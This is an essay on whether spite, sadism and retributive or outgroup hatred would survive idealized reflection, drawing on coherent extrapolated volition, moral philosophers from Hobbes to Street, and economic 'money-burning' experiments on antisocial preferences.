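# Whether spite and cruelty survive idealized reflection, knowledge and self-improvement

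## What spite, cruelty and idealized reflection mean here

Idealization means replacing a person's actual desires with those they would have under better conditions, such as more knowledge, more time to think or a chance to change themselves. Several theories of value are based on it. In the "ideal advisor" theories of the philosophers John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, for example, what is good for someone depends, roughly, on what a better-informed version of that person would want. Some AI researchers propose that a very powerful AI should act on people's idealized wishes, because the wishes people actually express are often confused or ill-informed.

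Many of those actual wishes are hostile, such as wanting rivals to fail, wrongdoers to suffer or enemy nations to fall. If such wishes would disappear under better conditions, idealization removes them without anyone forbidding them. If some would survive, anyone who acts on idealized wishes must either act on the hostile ones too or find a separate reason to exclude them.

The best-known proposal for AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that an AI should do what humanity would want after a long process of learning, thought and growth. He tried the idea out on an imagined man named Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. He also hopes to become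 a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one, and this hope would deepen over the years, even after he learned that such beings are a myth. But the AI also sees from the history of his wish that he wants Steve dead because he hates him, and that his talk of protecting others is rationalization. It works out that if Fred's hatred diminished, he would repudiate the killing and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's "volition", his word for what someone wants in the idealized sense.

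Almost anyone would give up a murder after losing the hatred behind it, so Fred's horror alone proves little. The AI could equally have weakened Fred's scruples and predicted a cheerful killer. Weakening the hatred is justified because Fred himself wishes to be rid of it. Philosophers call this a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. If Fred were proud of hating Steve, the AI would have no such justification. The example therefore shows how extrapolation removes a hostile wish that its holder already rejects, but it leaves open how many hostile people resemble Fred.

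### The four operations

Yudkowsky's formula describes what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Each of these changes would affect a hostile desire differently.

First, knowledge can change what a person wants by correcting false beliefs. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, and if he knew this he would ask for box B. Similarly, a man who wants to hurt his neighbour for burning down his barn would stop wanting to if he learned that lightning started the fire. Facts about oneself count as well. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he acts out of goodness. If he saw a printout of his own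 emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. But knowledge does not inherently make people kinder. The man whose barn burned down might learn that his neighbour did set the fire and had also poisoned his dog, and want to hurt him even more.

Thinking faster includes thinking longer and better. In Yudkowsky's example, someone wants to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The extra thought improves the plan without changing the goal, and it could improve a plan for revenge just as well. Arguments can also affect the goal itself. In the Arbital entry's example, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family but would drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. That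 prediction assumes that he cares more about civilizations than about ruining the Capulets.

Fred's case belongs mainly to the third operation, becoming more the person one wishes to be. Yudkowsky separates the "human", what we are, from the "humane", what we, being human, wish we were, and he wants extrapolation to include both. A related clause lets the AI ask beforehand whether Fred wants a given desire to count toward his volition. Both provisions depend on what people wish about themselves, and Yudkowsky allows that perhaps only a fifth of humanity would extrapolate to niceness. The Arbital entry also mentions greater self-knowledge and, "to some degree", greater self-control, and notes that this raises the problem of which parts of the self should control which others.

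The last operation is social. Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate people as they influence each other, rather than as they would become by making every decision alone, and he hopes that a model of this influence would capture the social forces that contribute to niceness. A hostile desire would then have to survive years of contact with its target and with third parties who object to it. But people also learn hatred from each other. Yudkowsky answers that the extrapolated population may judge some social influences, such as trash-talk television, not worth modelling. The outcome then depends on who does the judging. Later statements of the theory give this operation less prominence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists only knowledge, consideration of arguments, and self-knowledge with better self-control or self-modification.

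In a separate step, the AI then combines the results across people and acts where they agree. Yudkowsky expects hatred to have little influence on the combined result, because the wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But people whose hatreds cancel out in the total still hate each other, and hatreds that share a target, such as a small and unpopular minority, would not cancel.

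### Spite, sadism and their neighbours

So far "hostile" has covered several different things, and the four operations need not treat them alike.

Spite is a desire, held for its own sake, for another person to get less or not get what they prefer, even if one is worse off as a result. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) count an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate others' preferences. The psychologist David Marcus, whose test of spitefulness is described in Washington State University's *Spite raised to a new scale*, stresses that spiteful people accept harm to themselves in order to harm someone else, whereas an aggressor may risk little. One example from his work is a driver who takes longer to leave a parking space because another driver is waiting for it.

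Behaviour alone does not prove spite in this sense. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* defines spite as conduct that leaves both sides worse off in the short term, and adds that it may improve the actor's relative position. Suppose a player gives up one dollar to destroy three of a rival's, gaining two dollars relative to the rival. If he did it because the leader wins a prize, the rival's loss was only a means to that prize, and he has no spiteful desire as Macé and colleagues define one.

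Sadism concerns what the other person feels. Buhler, in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (2024), defines it as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, in some or all contexts. In everyday usage a sadist enjoys the suffering, but Buhler also includes people who want it without enjoying it. A guard who twists a prisoner's arm to hear him cry out is sadistic, and he would lose interest if the arm were numb. A woman who secretly burns her sister's letters to ruin her hopes of marriage is spiteful but not sadistic, because she has what she wants even if her sister never finds out and never grieves. Pure cases of spite like hers are probably uncommon. Buhler's impression is that nearly all the spiteful-looking acts we see in people aim at the victim's reaction. If so, spite and sadism mostly occur together.

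Cruelty is a broader word, and it describes conduct more than motive. Nell (2006), in *Cruelty's rewards*, defines it as deliberately inflicting physical or psychological pain on living creatures, "sometimes indifferently, but often with delight". Ainslie (2006), in *Cruelty may be a self-control device against sympathy*, a reply to Nell, insists on separating dispassionate cruelty from the savouring of a victim's suffering. The distinction matters for idealization. An overseer who whips labourers to speed up the harvest, and who would just as happily use a machine, has no hostile desire for reflection to remove. Idealization would have to give him the concern for the labourers that he lacks.

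Retributive desire is the desire that a wrongdoer suffer because he deserves it, whether or not his suffering prevents anything. For example, a woman whose brother was murdered may still want the murderer to suffer when he is old, paralysed and forgotten on a remote island, where his punishment could deter nobody. Macé and colleagues treat this as one variety of spite, and Buhler includes deserved suffering under sadism. Both classifications are consistent with their definitions, but there is a reason to treat retribution separately when discussing reflection. The woman sees her desire as a demand of justice, so she may not want to be rid of it, and Fred's way out would then be unavailable to her.

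Outgroup hate is a desire to harm another group, as distinct from a preference for helping one's own. A villager who diverts a stream to water his own village's fields may leave the next village dry without hating anyone. His neighbour feels outgroup hate if he wants the next village's well to fail even though he would gain no water from it. This motive often combines with the retributive one, and the hatred then comes with a justification. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, distinguishes sadists, who may enjoy inflicting suffering, from fanatics, who may believe it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", a class that can include everyone outside the ideology.

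In brief notes on humans that they describe as incomplete, Macé and colleagues call an unconditional preference for doing great harm to others rare and a preference for punishing perceived wrongdoing ubiquitous. They think the desire to do great harm to outgroups is more common than unconditional spite. They give no estimates. If this ranking is right, the hostile desires that matter most for idealization are the conditional ones, which depend on a belief about what the target did or is.

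### Ends, means and four fates

A terminal desire is for something as an end. An instrumental desire is for something as a means, and it lapses when the person sees that the means fails. Fred says he wants to kill Steve to keep others safe, which would make his desire instrumental. If he were telling the truth, he would lose interest in killing Steve once he was convinced that Steve was harmless or that a locked door would be enough to protect people, but he would actually look for another reason to kill him.

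A terminal desire can still depend on a belief. The woman who wants her brother's murderer to suffer wants it as an end, but she would stop wanting this man to suffer if she learned that the police had caught the wrong one. That knowledge would remove this desire but not her disposition to want such things. A desire can also be terminal even if it evolved because it was useful. Macé and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that vengefulness evolved because it deterred attackers. Even if that is true, an avenger can want revenge as an end, without thinking of deterrence, and can accept the evolutionary account without wanting revenge any less.

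Putting a hostile desire through the four operations has four possible outcomes. The desire may *dissolve*, if Fred learns the facts or loses his hatred and wants nothing further from Steve. It may *weaken*, so that Fred still wishes Steve ill but would make no effort to bring it about. It may *persist* at its old strength. Or it may *harden*, if Fred comes out with better reasons for killing Steve than he had before, and without his old misgivings. A desire is reflectively stable if its holder would keep it after examining it and having the chance to change it, which is a much stricter test than whether it survives learning the facts.

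We have some reason to expect terminal desires to be stable. Macé and colleagues, writing about AI systems, argue that preferences tend to be harder to change than other features of an agent's behaviour, because agents generally work to preserve them. An agent that wants X can foresee that losing the desire would mean less X. Fred is an exception because he has two conflicting terminal desires and sides with one against the other. Without such a conflict, someone could just as well use the power to change themselves to protect a hatred.

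Whether reflection weakens or hardens a hatred also matters for CEV. Yudkowsky first sketched rules for combining wishes in which a strong, consistent preference in 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one in 60%. He demoted these rules to an optional extra in the same essay. Under such rules, a hatred that reflection had weakened and left confused would count for little, even if most people had it. One that reflection had cleared of doubts would count for more than it does today.

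### The size of the dose

Evidence about which fate is likely has to come from people as they are, because nobody has ever applied idealization in full. Answering a reader's question, Yudkowsky said that full extrapolation would roughly approximate inserting new knowledge into someone's mind, having them think for a year, and seeing what their opinion is after fifty years of growing up. An experimenter can offer only a corrected statistic, some minutes of reflection, a weekend of discussion or perhaps a few months of shared work. Researchers also can't perform the third operation, which would let Fred simply turn his hatred down, though they can ask him whether he would like to.

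Yudkowsky classifies extrapolations of a person's wishes by "distance". A short-distance extrapolation yields a wish the person would readily agree with once someone explained it, while a medium-distance one yields a wish they would accept only after extended education and argument. He puts Fred's change of heart at medium distance. Most such experiments involve only short-distance extrapolation.

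They are therefore better evidence of which way hostility moves than of where it ends up. If an hour of some treatment reliably lowers hostility, more of the same will probably lower it further, at least for a while. If an hour does nothing, it may have been too short. Hostility could also fall and then rise, since the first facts a person learns about an enemy might correct a slander while later ones document a real crime. If a weekend of discussion cuts hostility by a tenth, that result fits a hatred that would be gone within a year just as well as one that would stay at nine-tenths of its original strength permanently.

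## Whether a fully informed and coherent person could still be cruel

If cruelty always depended on a mistake, nobody would need fifty years of observation to find out where it ends up. We could predict that it would disappear, just as we can predict that a man will stop digging for treasure once he learns that his map is a forgery. The hopeful argument about idealization has this form:

1. Every hostile desire either rests on an error or conflicts with the person's other values.
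2. Idealization removes errors and conflicts.
3. Therefore idealization removes hostile desires.

Cruelty may rest on errors about the victim, the hostile person himself or what the harm will achieve, and it may conflict with his other values. Even if both are true, it doesn't quite follow that a fully informed and coherent person would not be cruel. A desire can outlive the error it came from. A girl who hears at six that the neighbours poisoned her cat may still wish them ill at forty, long after learning that the cat died of old age. And a man torn between cruelty and kindness could become consistent by giving up kindness.

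### Whether anyone wants harm as an end

The argument is strongest if nobody ever wants another person's harm for its own sake. All hostility would then be a means to some other end, and a better-informed person could look for a harmless way to achieve it. Thomas Hobbes took this view of cruelty in *Leviathan* (1651). He traced cruelty to contempt, a lack of feeling for other people's calamities among those who feel safe themselves, and he could not conceive that anyone would enjoy other men's great harms "without other end of his own".

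Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, rejected Hobbes's picture of people as thoroughly selfish but came close to agreeing with him about malice. In his *Sermons* (1726) he wrote that men bear each other no ill will apart from emulation and resentment. He thought they do wrong to get some external good, and that even the worst of them would rather get it innocently if that were as easy and effective. He analysed envy in the same way. On his account, an envious violinist wants to equal or surpass his rival, and hopes she will break her wrist only because that would bring her down to his level.

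Suppose Butler is right about the violinist. If the violinist could overtake his rival by practising, learning this might cure him of his wish. But if he already plays as well as he ever will, only her broken wrist would put him ahead. Full information would confirm this, so a hostile desire can be instrumental without resting on any error.

Butler's exception for resentment is also large. In his sermon on forgiveness, he says that malice and revenge, unlike other vices, aim at another's misery as an end. In effect, he denies only that people wish to harm someone who has neither injured nor outdone them.

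David Hume's denial is similarly narrow. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) he doubted that "absolute, unprovoked, disinterested malice" had ever existed in anyone, and he wondered whether even Nero's cruelty came from constant fear and resentment. But he accepted provoked malice, and in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he had already listed the desire to punish our enemies with hunger and lust, among the impulses that come from instinct and that nobody can explain further. He also wrote there that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. If he was right about that, we can't count on reason to remove malice where it exists.

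In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), Arthur Schopenhauer names three basic motives of human action: egoism, the desire for one's own good; compassion, the desire for another's good; and malice, the desire for another's harm. An egoist may commit terrible crimes, but he treats the victim's suffering as a means, while a malicious man treats it as the end. Schopenhauer thought a malicious man might behave better if he were shown that hurting others would bring worse suffering on himself, but that he could no more be talked out of his malice than a cat could be talked out of its liking for mice.

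Friedrich Nietzsche went further and treated the enjoyment of cruelty as normal. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he recalls that princes once could hardly celebrate a wedding without executions or torture. He suggests that creditors accepted the right to hurt a defaulting debtor as repayment because the pleasure of hurting him made up for the lost money. He did not think these people were confused about anything. But he explains the creditor's pleasure partly as enjoyment of power over the powerless, so a follower of Hobbes could reply that the real end was power.

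One way to decide between them is to imagine giving the creditor an equally strong sense of power that hurts nobody, perhaps by letting him break in a wild horse. If he is just as happy, the debtor's pain was a means to that feeling, but if he feels cheated, the pain was at least part of what he wanted. Hobbes and Nietzsche would probably predict different reactions, and neither could tell by reasoning alone which prediction is right.

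### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

A desire for harm as an end might still be ill-founded if the person would lose it after properly considering the facts. Richard Brandt developed this idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called this kind of reflection "cognitive psychotherapy", although people carry it out on themselves.

The person starts with a desire, such as the wish to see a certain family ruined, and collects the relevant facts. A fact is relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire, and it must come from the science and evidence available at the time. He then brings these facts to mind as vividly as he can, with full belief and at moments when they can affect what he wants. He does this repeatedly, because one clear thought will rarely change a desire that took years to form. Throughout, he must avoid influences other than facts and logic, such as praise,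 threats or loaded language. Brandt calls the desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would disappear.

Brandt relied on the psychology of learning, in which people acquire many desires by association and can lose them when the association breaks down. He expected the treatment to extinguish desires with certain origins. Some depend on a false belief, such as the belief that the family cheated one's grandfather. Some come from the attitudes of parents or schoolfriends rather than from contact with the thing itself. Others generalize from an untypical case, such as a man's hatred of all sailors because one of them beat him when he was a boy. Early deprivation can also leave people with exaggerated cravings, so that someone who grew up powerless may want control over others long after he has plenty of it.

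Many ordinary hatreds seem to fit one of these descriptions, which supports the hopeful argument. But Brandt also accepted that a desire counts as rational if no amount of exposure would extinguish it, however it began. A sadist whose pleasure in others' pain is too deeply rooted to change would therefore pass the test. The treatment might even strengthen his desire, because vividly imagining a prisoner's screams, which helps a kind man take in what is bad about torture, would focus the sadist on the part he likes best.

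In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard raised the more general difficulty that vivid exposure to facts can change what people want without correcting any mistake. A dinner guest who kept picturing what was happening inside everyone's stomach might lose his appetite, but he would not have discovered that he was wrong to want dinner. Exposure can also weaken good feelings. Medical students get used to cutting up bodies, and a guard who hears screams every day may stop minding them. So if a man's hatred faded under Brandt's treatment, we would still have to ask whether he had understood something about his enemy or had grown tired of thinking about him.

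Defenders of extrapolation have recognized this problem. Arbital's account of extrapolated volition allows valid arguments but excludes influences that merely change a mind, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. It separates the two using conditions that the person would endorse. This works well for someone who wants to be fair to his enemies, because he will want to hear about their lives. But a proud sadist could object to a film about his victim's childhood just as he would to the pixels, saying that it had softened him without teaching him anything he cared about.

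### Whether reason itself excludes cruelty

Some philosophers argue that wanting to torture people is a failure of reason. If they are right, idealization could remove the desire even from someone who knows all the ordinary facts and is proud of his cruelty.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith holds that we have a reason to do whatever we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, has no false ones, and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes looking for a more coherent and unified set of desires, much as a scientist looks for a theory that accounts for scattered observations. Smith claims that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things to happen in any given circumstances. He accepts that if they would not, there are no reasons of this kind.

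Smith's evidence for this convergence is that moral argument has produced agreement before, for example on slavery and democracy. This gives his claim some support, but the people who came to agree mostly had some sympathy for others already, and wars and laws also helped to end slavery. People could also converge on a hostile desire. If everyone on reflection came to want murderers to suffer, Smith's claim would still be true.

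In later work, including *A Constitutivist Theory of Reasons* (2013), Smith tries to derive the content of those shared desires. Constitutivists derive the standards for a thing from what it is to be that thing. A toaster is something that toasts bread, so a good one toasts it well. Smith describes an agent as something that learns about the world and satisfies its desires in it, and an ideal agent as one that does both as well as possible. Some desires would interfere with this, as when a father who badly wants to believe that his son is innocent has a motive to misread the evidence. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must also have a strong desire not to interfere with its own ability to think and act, now or in the future, and to help preserve it. He then argues that it would be arbitrary to care about this ability only in oneself, so an ideal agent would also want not to interfere with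 other people's thinking and acting, and to help them stay able to do both. These desires would give it a strong motive not to torture people.

The weak point in Smith's argument is the move from oneself to others. People rely on their own future thinking to get anything done, so they have an obvious motive to protect it. A torturer doesn't rely on his victim's thinking in that way, and he can say that the difference between himself and his victim is not arbitrary to him. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not rule out all cruelty. A man who mocks his brother's stammer may hurt him badly without making him any less able to think or act.

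Christine Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She observes that people act under descriptions of themselves that they value, such as mother, soldier or friend, which she calls practical identities. According to Korsgaard, someone who asks why she should live up to any of them finds that she needs some such identity because she is a reflective being who needs reasons to act. In valuing her particular identities, she therefore already values her own humanity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, meaning that people can share them, so one person's humanity gives everyone else reasons too. She imagines a stranger tormenting someone, who asks how the tormentor would like it if someone did that to him. Korsgaard thinks he can carry on, but not exactly as before, because he has now heard a reason to stop.

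G. A. Cohen replied in the same book with the example of an idealized Mafioso. This man doesn't believe in relieving suffering or keeping promises for their own sake. He lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires him to do something hideous and he is tempted to back out, he steels himself, because backing out would mean losing his identity. Cohen argued that if identity creates obligations, then this man is obligated to do what his code requires.

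Korsgaard grants that the Mafioso's obligation to his code is in a sense real, because he endorses it. But she thinks he also has a deeper obligation to give up the role. In her view, the rule of reflection is to keep going until one reaches an answer that leaves nothing further to question. The Mafioso stopped too early, and she believes that following this rule would lead him to morality.

Whether reflection would lead the Mafioso to give up that life depends on her argument that reasons are public. If that argument fails, he could reflect fully and remain a Mafioso. His case is also awkward for anyone who expects second-order desires to make people kinder. Fred wishes he didn't hate Steve, but the Mafioso wishes to overcome his humane inclinations, so making him more the person he wishes to be would make him more ruthless.

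### The ideally coherent Caligula

The Mafioso has some reluctance that Korsgaard can build on. In *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of her lectures, Gibbard (1999) imagines an ideally coherent Caligula who has none. This Caligula wants to make other people suffer, and no false belief or conflicting value gives him a reason to stop. If his victim asks how he would like to be tortured, he can answer that he would hate it, and that this is why he is doing it to someone else. He can consistently prefer a world in which he tortures people to one in which they torture him.

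Sharon Street accepts that such a person is possible and tries to show that we can accept what follows. She is a constructivist about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) says constructivists hold that normative truths, if there are any, depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. In Street's version, someone has a reason to do something if the judgement that he has that reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of all his other judgements about reasons. The ideal Caligula's other judgements all favour torture, so on her view he has conclusive reason to torture people.

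The philosopher Kenneth Walden describes Street's dispute with Korsgaard as one about what could make judgements about reasons correct. Korsgaard's answer is practical reason as such, a faculty that every agent has, while Street's is the values a person happens to start with. If someone is coherently indifferent to other people's suffering, Street sees no ground for saying that he has a reason to ease it.

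Most people find it hard to accept that Caligula could have no reason to stop being cruel. Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that we may be confusing two questions. One is whether he has moral reasons to stop, and our use of the word "moral" may already commit us to saying that he does. The other is whether he has reason to stop, all things considered, given everything he values. We can call him a monster and still answer no to the second question.

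Street also asks readers to fill in the details of these "ideally coherent eccentrics" before judging them. The eccentric in her title, whom the philosopher Derek Parfit invented, cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses one of her two readings of this man, in which his preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting the operation he booked. As Street points out, his earlier selves are then effectively plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer. (Chappell prefers a reading that she doesn't consider.) Caligula is much easier to make coherent, because he never becomes the person he tortured.

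The real Caligula was probably not like the imaginary one. The Roman biographer Suetonius reports that he had people killed by many small wounds so that they would feel themselves dying, which sounds like pure sadism. But Suetonius also describes a man who was frantic with grief when his sister died, slept badly and hid under the bed during thunderstorms. These attachments and fears could conflict with his cruelty, and we can't tell from the imaginary Caligula which would prevail. Street thinks a perfectly coherent Caligula would be very unlike the people we know.

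The Arbital entry mentions a similar case, an imagined AI called a paperclip maximizer that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. According to the entry, the AI makes no mistake of fact or logic when it ignores moral arguments. This doesn't make its paperclips good, because in this theory the word "right" refers to what the speaker's own values would become after extrapolation. But the theory also seems to have the uncomfortable implication that if a coherent Caligula called his tortures right, he would be saying something true in his own sense of the word.

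### Harriet, with and without regrets

Most hostile people are presumably less extreme than either Caligula. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who sadistically wants her co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. Many people would say that Harriet doesn't really value her co-worker's suffering, and that an idealized Harriet would not want it.

Harriet has a sadistic desire about her co-worker and a desire to be rid of it. Carlsmith asks why the second should override the first, since both are just desires. One answer is that her wish to be rid of the sadism is probably supported by other things she cares about, such as her friendships, fairness and the life she wants, while the sadistic desire may have no such support. If so, she would lose less by dropping the sadism, and we wouldn't need a special rule that second-order desires always take priority. But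 this answer depends on what else Harriet cares about, and it would be different for someone whose friends all enjoy cruelty.

Her wish to be rid of the desire might also rest on an error. Suppose she dislikes her sadism mainly because she believes that God will punish her for it, or that colleagues can see it in her face. If she lost her faith, or learned that nobody had noticed, she might stop minding it. Learning more, which is supposed to dissolve hostile desires, would then have removed her main reason for wanting to be rid of one.

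If Harriet instead endorses her desire, her reason for endorsing it matters. If she thinks her co-worker deserves to suffer for stealing the credit for her work, learning the facts could change her mind or confirm her view, as with the man whose barn burned down. If she endorses the desire because she likes being someone who enjoys other people's failures, there is no belief about the co-worker to correct. Her other values could still give her a reason to reject it. For example, she might love her daughter, who likes the co-worker and would be miserable if he were. But Harriet could resolve that conflict by hoping that he suffers without her daughter seeing it.

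In another version of the case, Harriet has never thought about whether she wants to be like this. Idealization would make her think about it, and her decision might depend on what she read first or whom she talked to. Different ways of idealizing her could therefore give definite but conflicting answers.

Harriet may give up her sadism or keep it, depending on which other values she is given. Nobody has found a contradiction in the Harriet who keeps it. Smith and Korsgaard have tried, but their arguments depend on a step from valuing oneself to valuing others, which she can refuse to take. So it seems possible for a fully informed and coherent person to be cruel, although this doesn't prove that a human brain could hold such a mind. Thought experiments can't show how common such people are. To learn that, someone has to ask people who would enjoy a colleague's ruin whether they wish they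 wouldn't.

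## Harming others for its own sake

To test whether a desire to harm others for its own sake survives idealized reflection, someone would first have to find people who have it. Economists have looked for them by letting strangers destroy each other's money, and psychologists by giving people easy chances to cause pain.

### The price of another person's loss

Economists can describe spite with a simple formula:

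*utility = own payoff + a × other's payoff*

Utility measures how much someone likes an outcome, and *a* is the weight they give to what the other person gets. It is zero for a selfish person, positive for a kind person and negative for a spiteful one. Someone with an *a* of −0.5 would pay up to 50 cents to make the other person lose a dollar.

Suppose two players hold 10 dollars each, and one of them may pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of the other's. If his utility is his own money plus *a* times the other player's, he gets 10 + 10*a* by declining and 9 + 5*a* by paying. Paying is better for him only if *a* is below −0.2. Dislike of inequality can't explain why he pays, because the players started with equal amounts and he leaves them with 9 and 5.

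But the formula can't distinguish spite from a wish to be ahead. A player might not care how much the other player has, but value each dollar of lead at 25 cents. Destroying the money costs him 1 dollar and gives him a lead of 4 dollars, which is worth 1 dollar to him, so his tipping point is the same as that of someone with an *a* of −0.2. Like Butler's envious violinist, he wants the other's loss only as a means of getting ahead. We can infer from a negative *a* what someone will pay for, but we need other evidence to learn why.

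### Burning money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students at Warwick University, in groups of four and let them win money by betting. Two players in each group, chosen by alphabetical order, also received extra money. This left those two with about £11 each and the others with about £6. Each player could then pay to "burn" anyone else's money, at 2 to 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the session. Of the participants, 62.5% burned some, and on average players had nearly half their earnings burned by others.

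The price had no clear effect on whether people burned. If each player had been acting on a fixed *a*, raising the price from 2 to 25 pence should have stopped everyone whose *a* lay between −0.02 and −0.25. Either hardly anyone's *a* was in that range, or the players had other motives. Their choice of victims suggests that they had other motives. Players without a gift burned gift money much more readily than money won by betting. Many players with a gift expected this, and one explained, "So I fried them first". Most of this burning looks like a protest against unfairness or a response to an expected attack, so we can't conclude that 62.5% of people are spiteful.

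*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) describes an experiment designed to remove unfairness as a motive for harm. In its "joy-of-destruction game", students at Tilburg University earned money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings at no cost. The number of advertisements each student rated was random, so partners earned the same on average before any destruction.

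In the open version, students learned exactly what their partner had destroyed. They destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions, and less as the rounds went on. In the hidden version, each student could also lose up to €1.60 per round by chance, so victims usually couldn't tell whether their partner had destroyed anything. Students in this version destroyed something in 39.4% of decisions, and the rate did not decline. Students who could earn less from rating were no more destructive than the others, which is evidence against envy of a richer partner as the motive.

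Because destroying was free, even a very slightly negative *a* would explain it. A student who didn't care about his partner's money might also have destroyed some out of curiosity. Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann, in *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), therefore charged for destruction and let people play only once. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of these games, reports that the victim lost five times what the destroyer paid, as in the example above. In the open version, 10% of players paid to destroy, compared with 25.8% in the hidden version.

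The formula predicts that fewer people will pay in the hidden version, where the victim's money might have disappeared anyway. If the probability of that were one half, paying 1 dollar would destroy only 2.50 on average, and only someone with an *a* below −0.4 should pay. But more people paid, presumably because they could avoid looking nasty or could tell themselves that they had made no difference. So some people who would like to harm a stranger normally hold back. Like Fred, they have a hostile desire and a motive that opposes it, but a wish not to look nasty helps an idealizer less than a wish not to be nasty.

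### Fear

A player who expects an attack has reasons other than spite to destroy the other player's money. In the example with 10 dollars each, suppose he is sure that the other player will pay to destroy 5 of his. If he does nothing, he will finish with 5 and the other with 9. If he also destroys 5, they will both finish with 4. Someone who hates being behind might well pay a dollar to finish even. Equal starting sums therefore rule out dislike of inequality as a motive only when the other player can't destroy anything.

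Taking away the other player's power to strike is a good way to tell spite from fear, because it should remove only the fear. Jeon and Mago describe a "first-strike game" by Abbink and de Haan in which a player could pay to wipe out his partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to hit back. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players could do this and zero when only one could. In a simpler game by Simunovic and colleagues, about half the players struck when both could and 4% when only one could. Most of those who had attacked chose to defend themselves instead when given that option. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), which used a similar game with 176 people, also found that fear promoted attacks and spite did not.

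Other experiments found some destruction without any threat. Kessler and colleagues observed it in 15.5% of players who had nothing to fear, and Chowdhury and colleagues in about 11%. Destruction was free in Chowdhury's game but costly in the first-strike game, which may explain part of the difference. In Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye*, everyone decided whose money to burn, but only one randomly chosen player's decision counted, so that player couldn't lose anything to the others. Almost half still burned money. However, most of them burned richer players' money at least as much as poorer players', so envy or a sense of fairness may have replaced fear as the main motive.

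### Rank, power and something to do

If people destroy another player's money to get ahead, they should stop once they are ahead. Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen (2011), in *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, varied how much money each of two players had and found that people destroyed the other's money even when they already had more. They were especially likely to do so when both had the same amount, so that a small loss to the other would put them ahead. Both findings would fit people who want as large a lead as possible. To distinguish them from spiteful people, an experiment would have to offer a harmless way to gain the same lead. Someone who only wants the lead should accept it and leave the other's money alone, but these games offered only destruction.

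Concern for rank may also explain a difference between castes in India. In *Spite and Development* (2008), Ernst Fehr, Karla Hoff and Mayuresh Kshetramade report experiments in Uttar Pradesh, a poor northern state. In one game, a large majority punished partners who had cooperated. In other experiments, people from high castes were more willing than people from low castes to reduce someone else's payoff, whether to catch up or to stay ahead. Fehr and his co-authors suggest that a steep hierarchy teaches people to care about status. If so, spite should decline as less depends on rank, but comparing castes can't establish this because castes differ in many other ways.

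Some players may only want to have an effect on someone. In Prediger and colleagues' study of herders in southern Namibia, 16% of those who destroyed another player's money had also given more than the median to a common fund in a separate game. This explanation resembles the reply to Nietzsche that his creditor really wanted power. Someone who wants only to affect others would be just as happy with a chance to help them, and would lose nothing if he could no longer harm them.

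People might also destroy money because the experiment gives them nothing else to do. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) accept in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* that this is possible in the simplest games. Müller and colleagues found that adding a second activity alongside the game significantly reduced destruction. But Abbink and Sadrieh's students still destroyed a lot of money when they also had advertisements to rate, though rating advertisements may not have relieved their boredom much.

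Finally, participants may destroy money because they think the experimenter wants them to. Vorlaufer tested this with 480 people in rural Namibia. When participants had to tell the experimenter in person what they had done, 15.8% destroyed money, compared with 29.8% when the experimenter could find out but the other player couldn't. If they were trying to please the experimenter, destruction should have been most common when they had to report it in person, but it was least common then. However, the rate was 19.4% when even the experimenter couldn't find out, so a wish to please may account for some of the 29.8%. It can't easily explain why hidden destruction is so much more common than open destruction, since the experimenter offers the same choice in both.

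### How many people are spiteful

Karakostas and colleagues combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed money in about 30% of the decisions where they could. They found no sign that journals favour studies with more destruction. But the average includes feuds and contests. It also counts decisions rather than people, so it could mean that everyone is occasionally spiteful or that three people in ten are spiteful every time.

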